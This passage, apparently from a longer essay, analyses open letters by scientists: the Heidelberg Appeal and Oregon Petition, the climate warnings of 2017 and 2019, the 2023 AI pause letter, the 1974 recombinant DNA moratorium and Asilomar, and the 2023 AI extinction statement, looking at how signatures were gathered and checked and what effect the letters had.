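### Forty-nine laureates on both lists

The Heidelberg Appeal came out at the Rio summit, five months before the Warning. Its signatories said they were worried about an irrational ideology opposed to scientific and industrial progress, and they asked governments to base environmental decisions on science. They also wrote that they "fully subscribe to the objectives of a scientific ecology". *The Heidelberg Appeal*, an account by supporters, reports 425 signatories by the end of the summit and more than 4,000 later, including over 70 Nobel Prize winners. The Appeal's supporters, too, complained that the media had paid it very little attention.

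According to an encyclopedia entry, *Heidelberg Appeal*, 49 of the appeal's 72 laureates also signed the Warning. An encyclopedia entry is weak support for an exact number, and comparing the two lists directly would be better. But unless the count is too high by at least 13, most of the appeal's laureates signed both.

Of the 127 laureates who signed the Warning or the appeal, 55 signed only the Warning, 23 signed only the appeal, and 49 signed both. This gives the Warning 104 laureate signatures and the appeal 72. These totals are not a 59% to 41% vote on environmental regulation, because nobody asked the signatories to choose between the texts.

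A laureate could sign both the Warning and the Heidelberg Appeal without being careless, since a chemist may believe that people are destroying the forests and also that some environmentalists are hostile to chemistry. About 68% of the appeal's laureates signed the Warning, as did a majority of all living science laureates, so signing the appeal apparently did not make a laureate much less likely to sign the Warning. A signature is evidence that the signer agreed with the text, but it is poor evidence that they agreed with a position someone else later attached to it.

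In October 2004, James Inhofe, the Republican chair of the Senate's environment committee, told the Senate that 4,000 scientists, 70 of them Nobel Prize winners, had signed an appeal saying that no compelling evidence justified controls on greenhouse gas emissions (Inhofe 2004, *The Science of Climate Change*). The appeal does not mention global warming. If the encyclopedia's count is even roughly right, most of the laureates he cited had also signed Kendall's call to move away from fossil fuels to cut those emissions.

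### The Oregon Petition

Inhofe's other list was a true counter-letter. In early 1998 Arthur Robinson, a physical chemist at a small research institute in Cave Junction, Oregon, mailed thousands of American scientists a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, the agreement governments had reached the previous December to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The petition's signers declared that there was "no convincing scientific evidence" that such gases would cause catastrophic heating in the foreseeable future, and endorsed the view that more carbon dioxide might do good.

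The envelope also held a newspaper article, a scientific manuscript and a covering letter from Frederick Seitz, a past president of the National Academy of Sciences. Seitz urged recipients to return the card and offered more cards for their colleagues, so even Robinson could not have known how many people had seen the petition and thrown it away.

The governing council of the National Academy of Sciences objected in April, with one of its 17 members abstaining and another unable to take part. Its *Statement of the Council of the NAS Regarding Global Change Petition* (1998) said that the manuscript's format was "nearly identical" to that of articles in the Academy's own journal, but that neither that journal nor any other peer-reviewed one had published it. The council said that the petition had nothing to do with the Academy and did not reflect its expert reports, one of which, from 1991–92,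 had found that greenhouse warming was enough of a threat "to merit prompt responses". The council pointed to a study rather than trying to collect more names than Robinson had. In that study, a committee had reviewed the evidence and given its reasons, which readers can check in a way they cannot check a signature.

Robinson's critics focused on the signatories' names. The Seattle Times' *Jokers Add Fake Names To Warming Petition* (1998) reported that the list of 15,000 names included Perry Mason and Michael J. Fox, and listed the pop singer Geri Halliwell twice. Robinson said pranksters had duped him and that, with thousands of signatures coming in, there was "no way of filtering out a fake". He acknowledged making little attempt to verify credentials. The fact-checking site Snopes quotes the researcher Myanna Lahsen, who found that critics had planted false names to show how little anyone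 checked them.

The organisers later tightened their checks, and in *Explanation* (2007) they claimed to have independently verified 95% of the signatories with doctorates. They had removed Halliwell but kept Perry Mason, who was a real chemist. Robinson later told an audience in Washington that about 1,000 of some 32,000 names were still under inquiry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Spicing up the global warming debate again*. Even if all of those were false, 97% of the list would remain, so the petition's rules for who could sign weakened it as evidence more than the joke names did.

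Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate denial, points out that anyone with a bachelor's degree in one of the listed scientific fields could sign. By 2023 the petition had 31,487 signatories, including 9,029 with doctorates, and its website did not show how many of them worked on the climate. Millions of Americans hold such degrees. If five million people qualified, about 0.6% of them signed. Even if 99% of those five million had accepted the danger, the remaining 50,000 would have outnumbered the signatories.

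Some signatories also supported the petition only weakly. *Scientific American* once contacted a small sample of those who claimed doctorates in climate-related fields. According to Snopes, six would not sign again, three did not remember the petition, five never answered, and one had died. Eight others had signed based on an informal evaluation.

The petition was still useful in Congress, where it gave opponents of the treaty a reply to anyone who claimed that scientists agreed. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed the treaty, announced in *Climate Watch* (1998) that the organisers would shortly present the petition to Congress and the Clinton administration. Within weeks, critics of the treaty were citing it at hearings and on the Senate floor. It probably changed few votes, because the Senate had taken its position the summer before and President Clinton never submitted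 the treaty for approval.

Inhofe was still using that reply six years later. He credited the petition to Seitz, said it had over 17,000 signatories and defended "Dr. Perry Mason" against ridicule. He then argued, "The controversy over its existence is itself proof that no consensus exists." On that reasoning, a few hundred dissenters could disprove a consensus among any number of experts by publishing their names. The argument confuses consensus with unanimity, but it explains why the organisers of a counter-letter don't need a majority, only enough names for a politician to mention.

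### The second notice of 2017

William Ripple, an ecologist at Oregon State University, came across the 1992 Warning and decided it needed an update. Ripple, Wolf and colleagues published the update, *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity* (2017), in the journal *BioScience* with 15,364 signatories from 184 countries. They charted nine environmental measures from 1960 onward and found that only one, the ozone layer, had improved since 1992.

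The article was sent to 40 scientists, and one tweet went out. According to LB Commuter's *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*, it had 2,400 signatures within 48 hours and the rest within a month. The invitation, which TRANSCEND's *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity* reproduces, was open to scientists of any discipline, including medicine and economics. It stated that the article took six minutes to read and that endorsing it meant they "generally agree" with it.

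The list therefore has the same weaknesses as Robinson's Oregon Petition, which has about twice as many signatures. Researchers who have since used signatures to measure agreement among climate scientists had to look at who had signed and what they had published, rather than only count the names.

Some scientists publicly explained why they had not signed. Cottey describes a reply from three conservation researchers, Joseph Bull, Diogo Veríssimo and E. J. Milner-Gulland, who objected that the article had a top-down tone and contained virtually nothing about poor people. Like several of those who turned Russell down, they shared the concern but disliked the document.

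The University of Sydney, which employed one of the co-authors, reported in *Scientists' warning to humanity 'most talked-about paper'* (2018) that the article ranked sixth for online attention among more than nine million pieces of research. Endorsements had risen to about 20,000 in under four months. The university also said that the article had prompted speeches in Israel's parliament and British Columbia's legislature.

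Andrew Weaver, a climate scientist who led British Columbia's Green Party, gave the Canadian speech. Weaver (2017), in *Weaver delivers warning from 15,364 scientists to the B.C. Legislature*, told members that they had a responsibility to younger generations. On his website he counted 40 initial signatories at the University of Victoria and 61 at the University of British Columbia, a sensible way to make a global list matter to local politicians. But he wrote that he had run for office in 2013 because he took the warning so seriously, so he was already persuaded before the second notice. A speech of this kind also doesn't lead to a vote.

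Cottey, who is independent of the authors, thinks the warnings have been "quite successful" at being heard but have largely failed at being heeded. He cites the authors' own charts, in which nearly every harmful trend continued after 1992 at roughly its earlier pace. This is what one would expect if the Warning had no effect, but it could have had a small one, since nobody knows how the trends would have run without it. The ozone layer isn't evidence that the Warning worked, because governments had agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that damage it. Cottey's essay relies on broad trends, so it doesn't test the claim about legislatures. That would require tracking what members did after they heard the speeches.

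### Mickey Mouse signs in 2019

Ripple and his colleagues published another article in November 2019, which declared a climate emergency and had 11,258 signatures. Global News (2019) reported that the signatories included Professor Mickey Mouse and Albus Dumbledore, the headmaster in the *Harry Potter* books. People had signed by clicking a button on the university's website, according to The Washington Times (2019), and the organisers said they had screened the names but missed a few.

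They removed 34 names, which left 11,224. Bikernet's *Doomsday Climate Petition Blocked Over Mickey Mouse Signatories* quotes a statement from Oregon State University that most of the 34 were duplicates. The false and repeated names made up 0.3% of the list, so they hardly affected what it showed about scientists' opinions. But reporters who might have written about the climate wrote about the Mickey Mouse signature instead, and the university blocked access to the list two days after publication.

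Environmentalists had mocked Robinson's list for its false names in 1998, and false names appeared again on the AI pause letter in 2023. An open form lets organisers gather thousands of names in a month, but opponents can quickly discredit the list by pointing out the false ones. The Alliance of World Scientists, which Ripple set up to collect signatures, still accepts scientists from any discipline, including graduate students, but now validates each name before adding it.

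## The March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

More than 31,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training, but AI companies did not pause. The institute cited a precedent from 1974, when the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists around the world to postpone certain genetic experiments, and the biologists complied. The two requests differed in ways that largely explain the different results.

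### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March but became public about a week later. It called on "all AI labs" to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key companies. If they could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Companies could keep selling their existing systems, and most AI research would continue.

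During the pause, companies and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the rules should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on AI-generated media, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

The letter's main complaint was that companies had entered an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether people should automate all jobs, create minds that might replace humans, risk losing control of civilisation, or let machines spread propaganda, and it objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". It does not use the word "extinction", and somebody who cared only about propaganda and unemployment had reasons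 to sign. The letter also quoted OpenAI's recent statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and said that this point had come.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting the heads of several AI non-profits and experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The other signatories first learned of the letter when someone asked them to sign it. Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute, but the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

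### Counting the names

Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 signatories on 29 March. Two days later, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave more than 1,800. The institute claimed over 30,000 by September 2023 and displayed 31,810 in August 2026, an increase of fewer than 2,000 in almost three years.

Other counts are much higher. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that more than 30,000 people had signed within days, and Struckman and Kupiec gave a figure of over 50,000. Most likely, the higher figures include everyone who filled in the form, while the lower ones include only the names the institute had checked and displayed. If so, more than a third of the entries never reached the published list.

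The checks came after the letter leaked on social media ahead of its official release, when almost anyone could add a name. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, reported that Bill Gates and Sam Altman had appeared near the top of the list of signatories. Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's officers, told him that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then reappeared, along with the rapper Ja Rule's. Forum users discussing the *FLI open letter* found Xi Jinping listed as chairman of the "Poeple's Republic of China", and learned that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had not signed either.

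The fake signatures on the letter were more damaging than the cartoon characters on the climate lists, because readers could believe some of them. Altman's signature, if real, would have meant that the head of the leading company was asking his own staff to stop.

The Future of Life Institute stopped displaying new names at about 1,100 while it caught up with checking signatures. It now confirms each signatory's email address, filters out duplicates and has a staff member review the entry. It marks a signature as verified only if it has been in direct contact with the person or the person has said publicly that they signed. These checks are good evidence that the signatories are real, but they don't show whether the signatories know anything about AI. The institute counted over 1,500 professors among the signatories but didn't give their subjects.

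The experts who signed after being personally invited are the most useful part of the list, but the number who refused or ignored the invitation isn't public.

### Why the early signatories signed

Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses. They added nearly every early signatory connected with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where they were studying, because email from an MIT address was more likely to reach them. They asked for a half-hour conversation and offered two short questionnaires to people with less time. The 37 participants lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

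Few of these signatories expected a pause, though some wanted one. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, signed even though he thought the institute had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. He saw that the famous names could give the letter public impact. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

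Several hoped to influence the companies and mostly did not blame their staff. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because no company trusted the others to stop too. Reiner believed the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Others had given up on the companies and were writing to governments. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics. Joe Kwon, who works on making models more reliable, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed.

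Most of them worried about harms that had already begun or seemed close, such as convincing falsehoods, fraud with cloned voices, people growing attached to chatbots, and the power of a few companies. Most also mentioned jobs. Winfield was angry about how little support companies gave the low-paid workers who screen disturbing content for them. James Koppel, the software developer who feared extinction most, thought even a 1% chance of extinction was reason enough not to build anything beyond GPT-4.

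They all thought that companies were developing AI too fast, and none would leave it entirely to the free market, but they disagreed about how strict the rules should be. Three mentioned treating advanced AI like nuclear and biological weapons, while Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing.

Everyone in the sample had signed, apart from one former Microsoft executive whom Struckman and Kupiec also quoted, so the interviews don't explain why other researchers refused. They also can't show that signatories differed from other researchers, who might have named the same worries about jobs and falsehoods. The sample over-represented people from MIT, and the early signatories, many of whom the institute had approached personally, may have little in common with the tens of thousands who found the form online.

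The finding that few accepted the whole letter is more reliable than the sample suggests, because signatories should agree with the text more than other researchers do, and even those sampled had serious reservations. However, signatories with reservations had more reason to answer the email, since it let them explain themselves.

### The researchers whose work the letter cited

The institute cited a dozen works to support the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The first was a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. It covers the harms of building ever larger language models, which it describes as stringing words together by probability, without understanding.

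All four objected within days. Bender wrote that the harms they had described were about the concentration of power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to both the information people rely on and the natural environment, and "never" about AI becoming too powerful. In a passage that the blogger Axbom (2023) reposted, the four called it dangerous to be distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They argued that describing software as a powerful mind makes people trust it too much and shifts responsibility from its builders to the product. The DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* summarises what they wanted from regulators: transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices.

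Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the institute had also cited, had a different complaint. She had argued that existing AI could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war, and she told Reuters that AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to do so. Dan Hendrycks, another cited researcher, stood by the letter.

Tegmark replied that citing people only meant "they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. That defence fails for "Stochastic Parrots", because its authors rejected that sentence. They did not think the systems they had written about had human-competitive intelligence.

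The charge of distraction is harder to judge. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, feared that exaggerated claims would lead companies to lock down their models, making security flaws harder to fix. The institute answered that present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive", and that it had supported European and American measures against discrimination and misinformation. This reply is incomplete, because compatible concerns can still compete for news coverage and legislators' time. But the critics did not show that the letter had displaced other concerns. The two sides also agreed on more than their language suggested. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes the four authors agreeing with several of the letter's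 recommendations, including watermarks. Winfield, who signed the letter, shared their anger about exploited workers.

Mitchell also asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute suggested measuring the amount of computation used in training, which most researchers accept as a rough guide. But OpenAI had kept the amount used for GPT-4 secret, so no other company could know exactly what the limit was.

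Geoffrey Hinton objected that if Americans stopped, "the research will happen in China". Like Otto Hahn in 1955, he shared the worry but did not sign. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, also quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who called it a collective action problem, meaning that each company would lose by stopping while the others gained. The institute answered that six months is too short for a rival to catch up, but conceded that the safety measures it wanted would take longer than that. A pause short enough not to harm the leading companies would therefore probably have ended before the measures were ready.

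### Six months without a pause

On the first day, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not comment, and a spokesperson for Anthropic said it was helpful that people were debating different approaches to safety. None of the four companies then paused. Hurst notes in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments* that Meta released its Llama 2 model and Anthropic its Claude 2 before the six months were over.

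Neither model was generally as capable as GPT-4, so releasing them did not in itself breach the proposed limit. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, though he did not present this as obeying the letter. Google is the clearest case of a company going ahead, announcing in May that it was training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July, less than four months after signing. He had told a conference in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to go on record.

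In September, Tegmark similarly admitted to Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said his main aim was to make people feel safe discussing a slowdown, because many had been anxious but feared being "branded Luddite scaremongers". This was an attempt to create common knowledge of their concern. In March, however, the institute had called a pause by the racing companies its "central hope". Tegmark could have hoped for a pause without expecting one, but once the request had failed, he also had a reason to describe it as secondary. The interviews from April and May are better evidence, because the signatories said the same thing while most of the six months lay ahead.

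Tegmark was "overwhelmed" by the letter's success in starting a debate, and cited a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. The letter probably helped, but public worry would have grown anyway, because ChatGPT had come out only four months before the letter and GPT-4 in the same month. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, was harsher. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, he accused the organisers of "virtue signaling" and thought they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

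A year after the letter, Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had not paused and "if anything they have sped up". He welcomed the hearings, summits and draft laws that had followed, but concluded that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside". The letter had appealed to companies first and governments second, but he no longer expected the companies to act on their own. In 2025 the institute organised a petition for a ban on superintelligence. Pause AI, a protest group that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in May 2023, took its name from the letter. According to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), the institute is now the group's largest single funder.

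### The halt that biologists observed in 1974

When sceptics asked whether anyone had ever paused a technology like this, the institute pointed to recombinant DNA, made by joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s Berg was working with DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the new molecules might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain his staff were safe, so he put off that part of the work.

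By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Scientists at a conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. Time's *Doomsday* recounts that by then scientists were requesting materials for the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up. Berg said he was "really shocked".

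In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would attach DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also advised caution about inserting other animal DNA, and asked for an international meeting early the next year and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

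Many scientists protested the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that it was "universally observed" and calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Universal compliance would be hard to prove, because nobody was inspecting every laboratory. If the claim is even nearly true, scientists who disagreed with the letter still complied with it, so compliance doesn't show how many scientists shared the committee's fears.

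### Why biologists stopped and AI companies did not

Berg's signatories included people doing the experiments, such as Cohen and Boyer, who had helped to invent the technique. By signing, they promised to pause their own work. When Vice reported on the pause letter, nobody from OpenAI had signed it. Some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft had, but they could not make their employers pause. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, signed the letter but then said he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea.

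A biologist could also comply alone by choosing a different experiment, and she could tell from the letter whether her plans fell under either type. An AI company had to guess whether an unfinished model would turn out more powerful than GPT-4, and its managers answered to investors who expected it to compete. The small number of such companies should have made an agreement easier, but each had reason to fear that another would use the pause to get ahead.

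The biologists had less to lose by stopping. They gave up time on two kinds of experiment, and perhaps the credit for a discovery, but could carry on with the rest of their work. The meeting that would decide what came next was about seven months away, not much longer than the six-month pause the institute requested in 2023. An AI company that stopped for that long could have lost customers and staff in a market that its executives thought one company might dominate.

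Finally, Berg's committee acted for the Academy's research council and with its endorsement. A scientist who ignored the letter would have defied the most prestigious scientific body in the country and risked annoying the NIH, which paid for most of the research. The Future of Life Institute is a campaign group with no such standing in the AI industry and no control over the industry's funding.

Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The most likely is the disadvantage of stopping alone, since both Kuipers, who signed, and Pichai, who did not, saw it as the obstacle. That disadvantage would have remained even if more company employees had signed.

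### Asilomar, the federal guidelines and Congress

In February 1975, about 150 scientists from several countries met with lawyers and 16 journalists at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The summary statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), gives the main question as whether the pause should end. After four days, most participants agreed that research should resume under strict safeguards.

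An NIH committee turned their recommendations into federal guidelines, which the NIH issued in July 1976. The guidelines matched precautions to the danger of each experiment, with four levels of physical protection and three of biological protection. The physical levels ranged from ordinary good practice to laboratories with airlocks where workers showered on leaving. The middle biological level required researchers to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants, and it relaxed them over the following years as experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

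Members of Congress proposed bills to regulate the research, but none became law. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance in 1977, although the National Library of Medicine says that no state or local proposals became law either. The scientists' self-regulation eased public concern and probably made a federal law seem less necessary. But the guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money, so private companies could choose whether to follow them. The failed bills would have made the rules compulsory for companies too.

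## The May 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023, about two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI. Unlike the pause letter, it did not call for anyone to stop work. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, although none of them had signed the pause letter. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, but Yann LeCun of Meta, who had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with them, did not. Headlines said experts were warning of extinction, and politicians soon began to quote the statement. In July, BCS, the United Kingdom's chartered institute for IT, published a counter-letter with nearly four times as many signatories as the statement had at its launch.

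### What the sentence commits a signatory to

The signatories said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they placed it "alongside" other dangers to whole societies, giving pandemics and nuclear war as examples.

Mitigating a risk means reducing it, so a signatory has to think that some risk exists but doesn't have to think it is large. A researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at one in a thousand could still call reducing that risk a global priority. With eight billion people alive, that chance is equivalent to eight million deaths on average, more than the roughly seven million that governments have officially attributed to Covid-19.

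The phrase "a global priority" does not specify how high the risk should rank. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), who criticised the statement within days, interpreted global priorities as the most important and urgent problems facing humanity. They thought other dangers from AI were as important and much more urgent. But governments have dozens of priorities at once, and a signatory may have meant only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be one of them.

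The word "alongside" could mean that AI is as dangerous as pandemics and nuclear war, that it deserves as much effort, or only that it belongs on the same list. Most pandemics would leave nearly everyone alive, so a hurried reader might think the statement means AI could do about as much damage as Covid-19. Equal effort would also be a modest demand. Bruce Schneier, who signed without expecting extinction, called matching the world's effort on future pandemics "a really low bar".

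The sentence gives no probability, date, mechanism or remedy. Lazar and his colleagues thought that "risk from AI" implied a system acting on its own, and objected that people using AI recklessly or maliciously could do the same harm much sooner. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had a broader range of dangers in mind. In an email reported by Bova in *Entrepreneur*, he listed biological weapons deadlier than natural pandemics, global misinformation, and a dependence on AI that would make it hard to switch off. The Center sorted the dangers into eight categories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). Some of them, such as personalised disinformation, would not obviously cause extinction.

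The statement named no specific policy, and its signatories favoured very different ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, and supported government licences for companies that make the most advanced models. David Krueger, a professor who works on AI safety, wants an international ban on developing more powerful systems. Krueger (2026) wrote in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that AI would surpass human intelligence in all areas in roughly five years unless people changed course, and that extinction could be more likely than not. He may have been less pessimistic in 2023, but he could have signed the statement either way. If the statement had called for licences or a ban, either Altman or Krueger would probably have refused to sign.

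Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that Hendrycks kept the statement to one sentence to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about particular risks or how to prevent them. The brevity also suited the preamble's aim of creating common knowledge. Many signatories of the pause letter could say they agreed with only parts of it. That is harder to say about a single sentence, though Schneier did.

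### Who signed

The organisers first shared the text with a few well-known researchers, including Hinton, according to Roose. It then reached the major AI companies, where some employees signed. More than 350 people had signed by the launch, and Time later reported more than 500. By October 2024 the Center for AI Safety listed about 690 names, each with a job title. It labelled about 310, or 45%, "AI Scientists" and nearly all the rest "Other Notable Figures".

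The AI scientists who signed include Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and professors from Chinese universities. Many others are employees of the AI companies. Dozens of signatories gave Google DeepMind as their employer, and more than 25 gave OpenAI, which had nobody on the pause letter when *Vice* reported on it. The Center used the label "AI scientist" loosely, applying it to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and to a director of marketing science at Meta, but not to Altman.

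The other academics who signed include the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett, many physicists, a professor of art, and William Ripple, the ecologist who organised the climate warnings of 2017 and 2019. The public figures include Bill Gates, the musician Grimes, a former president of Estonia, and Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives. Signatures from philosophers or musicians may help make the worry respectable, but they provide almost no evidence of what AI researchers believe.

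A few people who had disliked the pause letter signed this statement. They included Moshe Vardi, who disagreed with almost every line of the earlier letter, and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who worried that existing AI could make nuclear war more dangerous. The phrase "extinction from AI" is broad enough to include her concern.

According to its press release, the Center checked signatures by email or personal contact before the launch. Later signatories had to reply to a verification email, and the organisers warned them of a delay before their names appeared. The checks were a sensible precaution, since someone had falsely signed the pause letter as Sam Altman two months earlier.

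The Center did not say how many people received the statement or declined to sign it. Because the statement spread from eminent researchers to the companies, the list probably over-represents people who already knew someone on it. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also took little risk by signing, because the heads of their companies had also signed. A junior researcher might even have hoped to please her boss. Hinton's signature is better evidence of sincerity, because he had left his job at Google that month to speak more freely.

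### LeCun, Meta and other absentees

*Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported that LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a press event in Paris in June 2023 that the idea of AI posing a grave threat to humanity was "preposterously ridiculous". He had "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, but thought this was many years away. He argued that the fear of a takeover projects human nature onto machines, that any AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". He said people worried because they could not imagine how to make a technology safe before it existed. He added that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, yet engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable.

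LeCun's turbojet comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that AI must be unsafe because nobody yet knows how to make it safe. It is less reassuring about extinction, because engineers learned from engines that failed, and nobody would be left to learn from a failure that killed everyone. LeCun could answer that smaller failures would come first and give warning, and this is probably the main disagreement between the two sides. His confidence that people would not build an unsafe system also depends on companies noticing the danger and stopping, perhaps while a competitor carries on.

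Meta's leaders did not sign either. Hogg (2023) reported in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* that Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, compared the fears to past "moral panic" over video games and bicycles, and warned against regulating too early. Meta had a commercial reason to oppose early regulation, because strict licensing could have made it difficult to release models for others to download and adapt, as it did with Llama 2 in July 2023. Its refusal to sign may have served its interests, as the other companies' signatures may have served theirs.

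LeCun does not seem to have held his view out of loyalty to Meta, because he kept it after leaving. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called talk of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", and said that some teenagers had become depressed after reading it. Meta's staff were not unanimous. Nobody from the company had signed the statement at its launch, but by October 2024 the signatories included a research scientist at Meta AI and the marketing director.

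Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and has taught machine learning to millions of people online, was another prominent sceptic. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, and said he would talk to people who might explain the risk to him. He also cited the Stanford computer scientist Chris Manning, who believed that a "large, quiet majority" of AI researchers did not share the views of those who talked about existential risk.

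Hendrycks had told Roose nearly the opposite, that many people in AI were privately worried. Both men were describing colleagues who had not spoken publicly, and neither gave a number. They could both be right, since many researchers might worry privately while even more do not. Surveys of AI researchers are a better guide than either man's impression.

Other critics thought the statement focused on the wrong problem. Deborah Raji, who studies how to hold AI companies accountable, asked Vice why a danger had to threaten humanity's existence before it mattered. Lazar and his colleagues wanted governments to start with the harms AI was already causing, and doubted that anyone who neglected those would cope with the risks of future systems. Someone could accept all these objections to making extinction a priority and still believe the risk is real.

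### What a chief executive's name adds

Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AI might end humanity while they ran companies that were racing to build more powerful AI. Their signatures look like admissions against their own interest, which courts sometimes give special weight because people rarely lie to their own disadvantage.

The best evidence that the industry leaders who signed the statement meant it is what they said before they had much to sell. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI and so before it had a product to advertise, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Hendrycks also said that some industry leaders had previously voiced their fears only in private, where they would have gained no publicity. This is weaker evidence, because Hendrycks organised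 the statement and nobody else can check those conversations.

Business leaders with no AI models to promote had similar fears. A survey at a Yale conference that June polled 119 chief executives, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, and 42% said that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. The executives had no special knowledge of AI, so the survey is poor evidence that the danger is real, but it does show that executives who aren't selling AI can also fear it.

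The rival explanation is that the statement was good publicity and might lead to favourable rules. Brian Merchant, a columnist for the Los Angeles Times, had argued in March that for someone in Altman's position, giving apocalyptic warnings about the power of AI "serves your marketing strategy". A warning about future systems gives customers no reason to stop using present ones, and suggests that the company is about to make something extraordinary. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected a link with executives' calls for regulation. He noted that social media companies had asked for regulation and then had a say when legislators wrote the laws. He also complained that the Center's funding was opaque, but he had no evidence that the companies were behind the statement.

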